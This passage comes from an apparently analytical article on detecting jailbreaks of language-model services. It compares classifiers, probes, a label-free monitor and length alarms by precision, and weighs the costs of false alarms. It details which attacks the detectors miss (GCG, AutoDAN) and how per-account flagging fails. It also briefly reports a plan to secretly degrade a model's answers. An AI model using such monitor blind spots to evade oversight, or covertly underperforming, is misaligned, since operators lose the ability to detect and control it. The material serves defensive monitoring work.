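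The classifier then labeled each week's prompts itself and was retrained on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels. PromptGuard, a small ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13% of jailbreaks even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These results probably overstate the classifier's performance. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, so many of the test prompts repeated wording from the training data with a different question attached. This is partly realistic, since people do copy popular jailbreaks. The data set also leaves out attacks that take several turns or work for only one question. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only about 20 false alarms among the 19,650 harmless prompts, so a few jailbreaks mislabeled as harmless could noticeably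 change the result.

Retraining also needs enough human-labeled data to start from. With human labels for only one week, the self-trained classifier could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98% it caught without retraining.

The classifier did badly on attacks unlike those in its training data, catching 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts. A perplexity filter catches nearly all ordinary GCG prompts, so an anomaly signal that takes little compute can catch attacks that an otherwise much better classifier misses. The benefit depends on how often people use GCG against real services. Piet and colleagues think such attacks are less common because they take money and expertise.

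For new kinds of attack, the researchers built a separate monitor that needs no labelled examples:

1. It checks whether the reply to a prompt is harmful, and ignores the prompt if not.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question.
3. The monitor attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
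4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5% of all attempts, with a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 59% of GCG prompts and 40% of AutoDAN prompts, several times as many as the classifier did. But at a base rate of 0.1%, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Using both together raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In a million responses at the illustrative base rate, that means roughly one more jailbreak caught and 1,000 more false alarms. It makes more sense for analysts to use the monitor to discover new attacks, as Piet and colleagues suggest.

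### A million responses

Suppose a service generates a million responses and 1,000 of them are successful jailbreaks. If b is the base rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

The table applies this formula to a length threshold, SENTRY, single-pass detection (SPD) and the retrained classifier. SENTRY and SPD both use the probabilities at the start of a reply.

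| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 1,500 tokens | 33% | 14% | 330 | 139,860 | 0.2% |
| SENTRY | 98% | 25% | 980 | 249,750 | 0.4% |
| SPD | 93% | 12% | 930 | 119,880 | 0.8% |
| Retrained classifier | 99.7% | 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |

The rates come from different tests, so the rows don't give a fair ranking. SENTRY's recall is for two Llama models, and SPD's rates are for Vicuna. The retrained classifier's recall covers jailbreak attempts as well as successful jailbreaks.

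The length figures are the least reliable, because the 14% from *VerbosityGuard* is a rate for refusals, not ordinary answers. Precision would be 0.7% if 5% of ordinary answers ran past 1,500 tokens, and 0.1% if 30% did.

These uncertainties don't change the main result. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. SPD would have to cut its false-positive rate from 12% to 0.09% without losing any recall. In a data set with 17% jailbreaks, like the one Piet and colleagues built, 61% of SPD's alarms would be real at its current 12% rate.

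*CT0* (2026) describes a two-stage detector that reached a precision of 98.4% on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests. Its false-positive rate was 14.8%, so its precision would be only 0.6% if 0.1% of requests were harmful. The harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. But the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 150 before half of the alarms were real.

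### What an operator can do with an alarm

A false alarm does little harm if the operator only logs it and a great deal if the operator closes an account. The options below are ordered roughly by how much harm a false alarm would do, starting with the least.

Logging 140,000 flagged responses is cheap, but customers may object to having them stored. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers had given feedback on data retention, and the company was offering eligible customers a version with no retention. It also planned a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review.

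*VerbosityGuard* puts the price of using a language model as a second classifier at up to $0.01 per response. The next table uses that price and assumes that a person needs two minutes to review an alarm, which is a guess.

| What gets checked | Number of checks | Cost at $0.01 each | Human review | Successful jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 33,333 hours | 0% |
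| Length alarms | 140,190 | $1,402 | 4,673 hours | 67% |
| SENTRY alarms | 250,730 | $2,507 | 8,358 hours | 2% |
| SPD alarms | 120,810 | $1,208 | 4,027 hours | 7% |
| Retrained classifier's alarms | 1,996 | $20 | 67 hours | 0.3% |

The last column assumes the check never makes a mistake. The costs exclude running the first detector. This omission matters most for the retrained classifier, because a 3-billion-parameter model has to read every prompt.

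Screening by length saves about $8,600 but misses 670 successful jailbreaks, which is roughly $13 saved per missed jailbreak. Few operators who worry about dangerous instructions would accept that trade. At *VerbosityGuard*'s lower price of $0.001 a check, the saving would be $1.30 per missed jailbreak.

For every million responses, reviewing the length alarms by hand would take more than two people a full year, and even the retrained classifier's alarms would take one person more than a week. Human review is therefore only realistic near the end of the process, and reviewers still have to decide what to look at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a first version of a scale to help them prioritize. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the scale rates successful cyber jailbreaks by what they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easily other people could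 find and use them.

If the operator withheld every flagged response, SPD would block about one in eight ordinary replies and SENTRY about one in four. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, about a thirtieth of SPD's false-positive rate, and the company's researchers later wrote that this increase had limited how practical the system was.

Suspending accounts after a single flag would remove many of the most active legitimate users, even with the most accurate detector in the table, because every request is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

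### Two-stage screening at Anthropic

Anthropic's classifiers show what a company with full access to its model can achieve. They detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. They work differently from token-level anomaly detectors but must also screen a very large amount of harmless traffic.

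*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares an updated version of the Constitutional Classifiers system with three successors. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

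| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Share of real queries flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

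The last two systems work in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic, passing suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute and decides whether to flag them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to another check, not a refusal. In the final system, the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges were ultimately flagged.

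That first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity at each token into a harmfulness score. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. This weakens the case for using length as a compute-free first filter, since a provider can get a far better signal with almost no extra computation, although customers of a commercial API can't.

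A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long reply, and a single high score can cut off the rest. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training and using a running average in deployment. Suppose one harmless token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2. On its own, a score of 8 means a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of the 16 scores is −1.4, or about 20%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is still 2, or 88%, so smoothing preserves a sustained signal.

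The second stage adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. If an exchange scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, the combined score is −0.7, or a probability of 33%, so a low classifier score can outweigh a high probe score.

Some published comparisons make the improvement in false alarms look larger than it is. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is a share of conversations in a small sample and the second is a share of queries in a month of traffic. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% rate of the older system's updated version. The final system also flags slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

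The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as the share of all queries flagged, which would include any real attacks. It therefore isn't quite a false-positive rate, and the system's precision is unknown without a count of how many flagged queries were real attacks.

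The evidence for the cost reduction looks stronger than the evidence for robustness. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Testing found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the previous generation's rate of 0.019.

Adding a second stage doesn't always help this much, and it is worth running only if it can correct the first stage's mistakes. With a lowered threshold, the fast first stage in *CT0* caught 95.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 16.2%. Sending uncertain cases to a slower model caught 94.4% at a false-positive rate of 14.8%, which is much the same trade-off, and the slower model had to run on about a third of the requests.

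### False alarms on Claude Fable

Anthropic's latest models have broader safeguards, and false alarms have been more visible. When Fable 5 launched, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. But if a session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, the rate per request would be about 0.26%, which is still about five times as high.

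Anthropic made these false alarms less disruptive by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Most people would presumably prefer a somewhat weaker answer to none. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had also planned to secretly make Fable less effective on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible.

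Anthropic had set the classifiers to flag many requests it knew were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets just past the classifier reaches only low-risk material, and the attacker has to go much further to get anything dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for accepting false alarms, and precision doesn't measure this benefit.

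The same post shows how a single reported jailbreak can lead to more false alarms. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could already find the same vulnerabilities, so ordinary programmers were interrupted more often to prevent something that other models would do anyway.

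Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that almost all biology queries triggered the classifier at launch, and that rewriting its rules and retraining it cut these interventions by about 85%. In September, with Fable 5.1, the company said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

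These improvements are hard to judge without knowing the rates before and after, or how many real attacks the new classifiers miss. Part of the 60% comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, so requests that were once correctly flagged no longer trigger an alarm. An operator could reduce its reported false alarms in the same way without improving the detector.

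A company can also lose business because of false alarms. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. He is only one source, but customers who can easily switch models have little reason to tolerate interruptions.

### Repeated flags on one account

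A weak alarm may become useful if the same account triggers it many times. Each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is about 2.4 for the length threshold, 3.9 for SENTRY and 7.8 for SPD.

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and all of that account's responses are successful jailbreaks. The odds that a given account is an attacker's start at 1 to 999. If flags are independent, each length flag multiplies those odds by 2.4. After eight flags in a row the odds are just short of even, and after nine they are more than 2 to 1. It would take six flags in a row with SENTRY and four with SPD.

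Even an attacker would almost never trigger nine length flags in a row. The threshold catches only a third of successful jailbreaks, so about one attacking account in 21,500 would be flagged on all nine. An operator would also have to count the unflagged responses, each of which lowers the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by about a fifth. On average, it would take around 60 successful jailbreaks to reach even odds, and by then the attacker probably has what they wanted.

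The independence assumption is also badly wrong for length. Someone who uses a model to write long reports will go past 1,500 tokens nearly every time. If 1,000 of a million accounts belong to attackers and 1% of the rest always get long replies, nine flags in a row would pick out nearly 10,000 honest accounts. Even if every attacker also got a long reply every time, only about one flagged account in eleven would be an attacker's.

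Comparing an account with its own past would remove many of these false alarms, since the report writer's replies were always long. But it would miss an attacker who had just opened an account, and it would flag honest customers who start a new project.

Combining different kinds of signal is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about attacks than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. An operator can't expect the same benefit from combining a loop alarm with a length alarm, because a long loop triggers both. Either alarm would be better combined with a signal that long, legitimate work rarely produces, such as a series of refusals followed by reworded versions of the same request.

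### Output caps and volume alerts

An operator can limit the damage from resource exhaustion by capping output length, without identifying the attacker. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, a loop of 100,000 tokens costs $5, and a cap of 4,000 tokens would reduce that to 20 cents. The cap works whatever caused the loop, so its effectiveness doesn't depend on how common attacks are. A 4,000-token cap would probably be acceptable for a shop's customer-service assistant, but it would be too low for a programming service.

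A cap on the length of each reply does little against attacks that use many expensive requests. The prompts in the ReasoningBomb study produced about 18,800 output tokens on average, which would cost 94 cents at this price and stay under a cap of 32,000. An attacker would need more than 1,000 of them to run up a bill of $1,000. A daily limit of two million output tokens per account would stop the attack at $100 and leave room for an agent that uses 180,000 tokens in an afternoon.

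Alerts on an account's total output need more care than hard limits because operators usually set them closer to normal use. Suppose an alert fires when an account's daily total exceeds a level that the account normally passes on one day in a thousand. Each customer would trigger an alert less than once every two years, but a service with 100,000 active accounts would get about 100 alerts a day without any attacker, and more on days when many customers were busy.

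Such alerts are better suited to detecting stolen credentials and runaway programs than jailbreaks. A false alarm also does less harm in those cases, because the operator can send the alert to the customer instead of a reviewer. If a customer's program retried a failed command all night, the customer will probably want to know, even if there was no attack.
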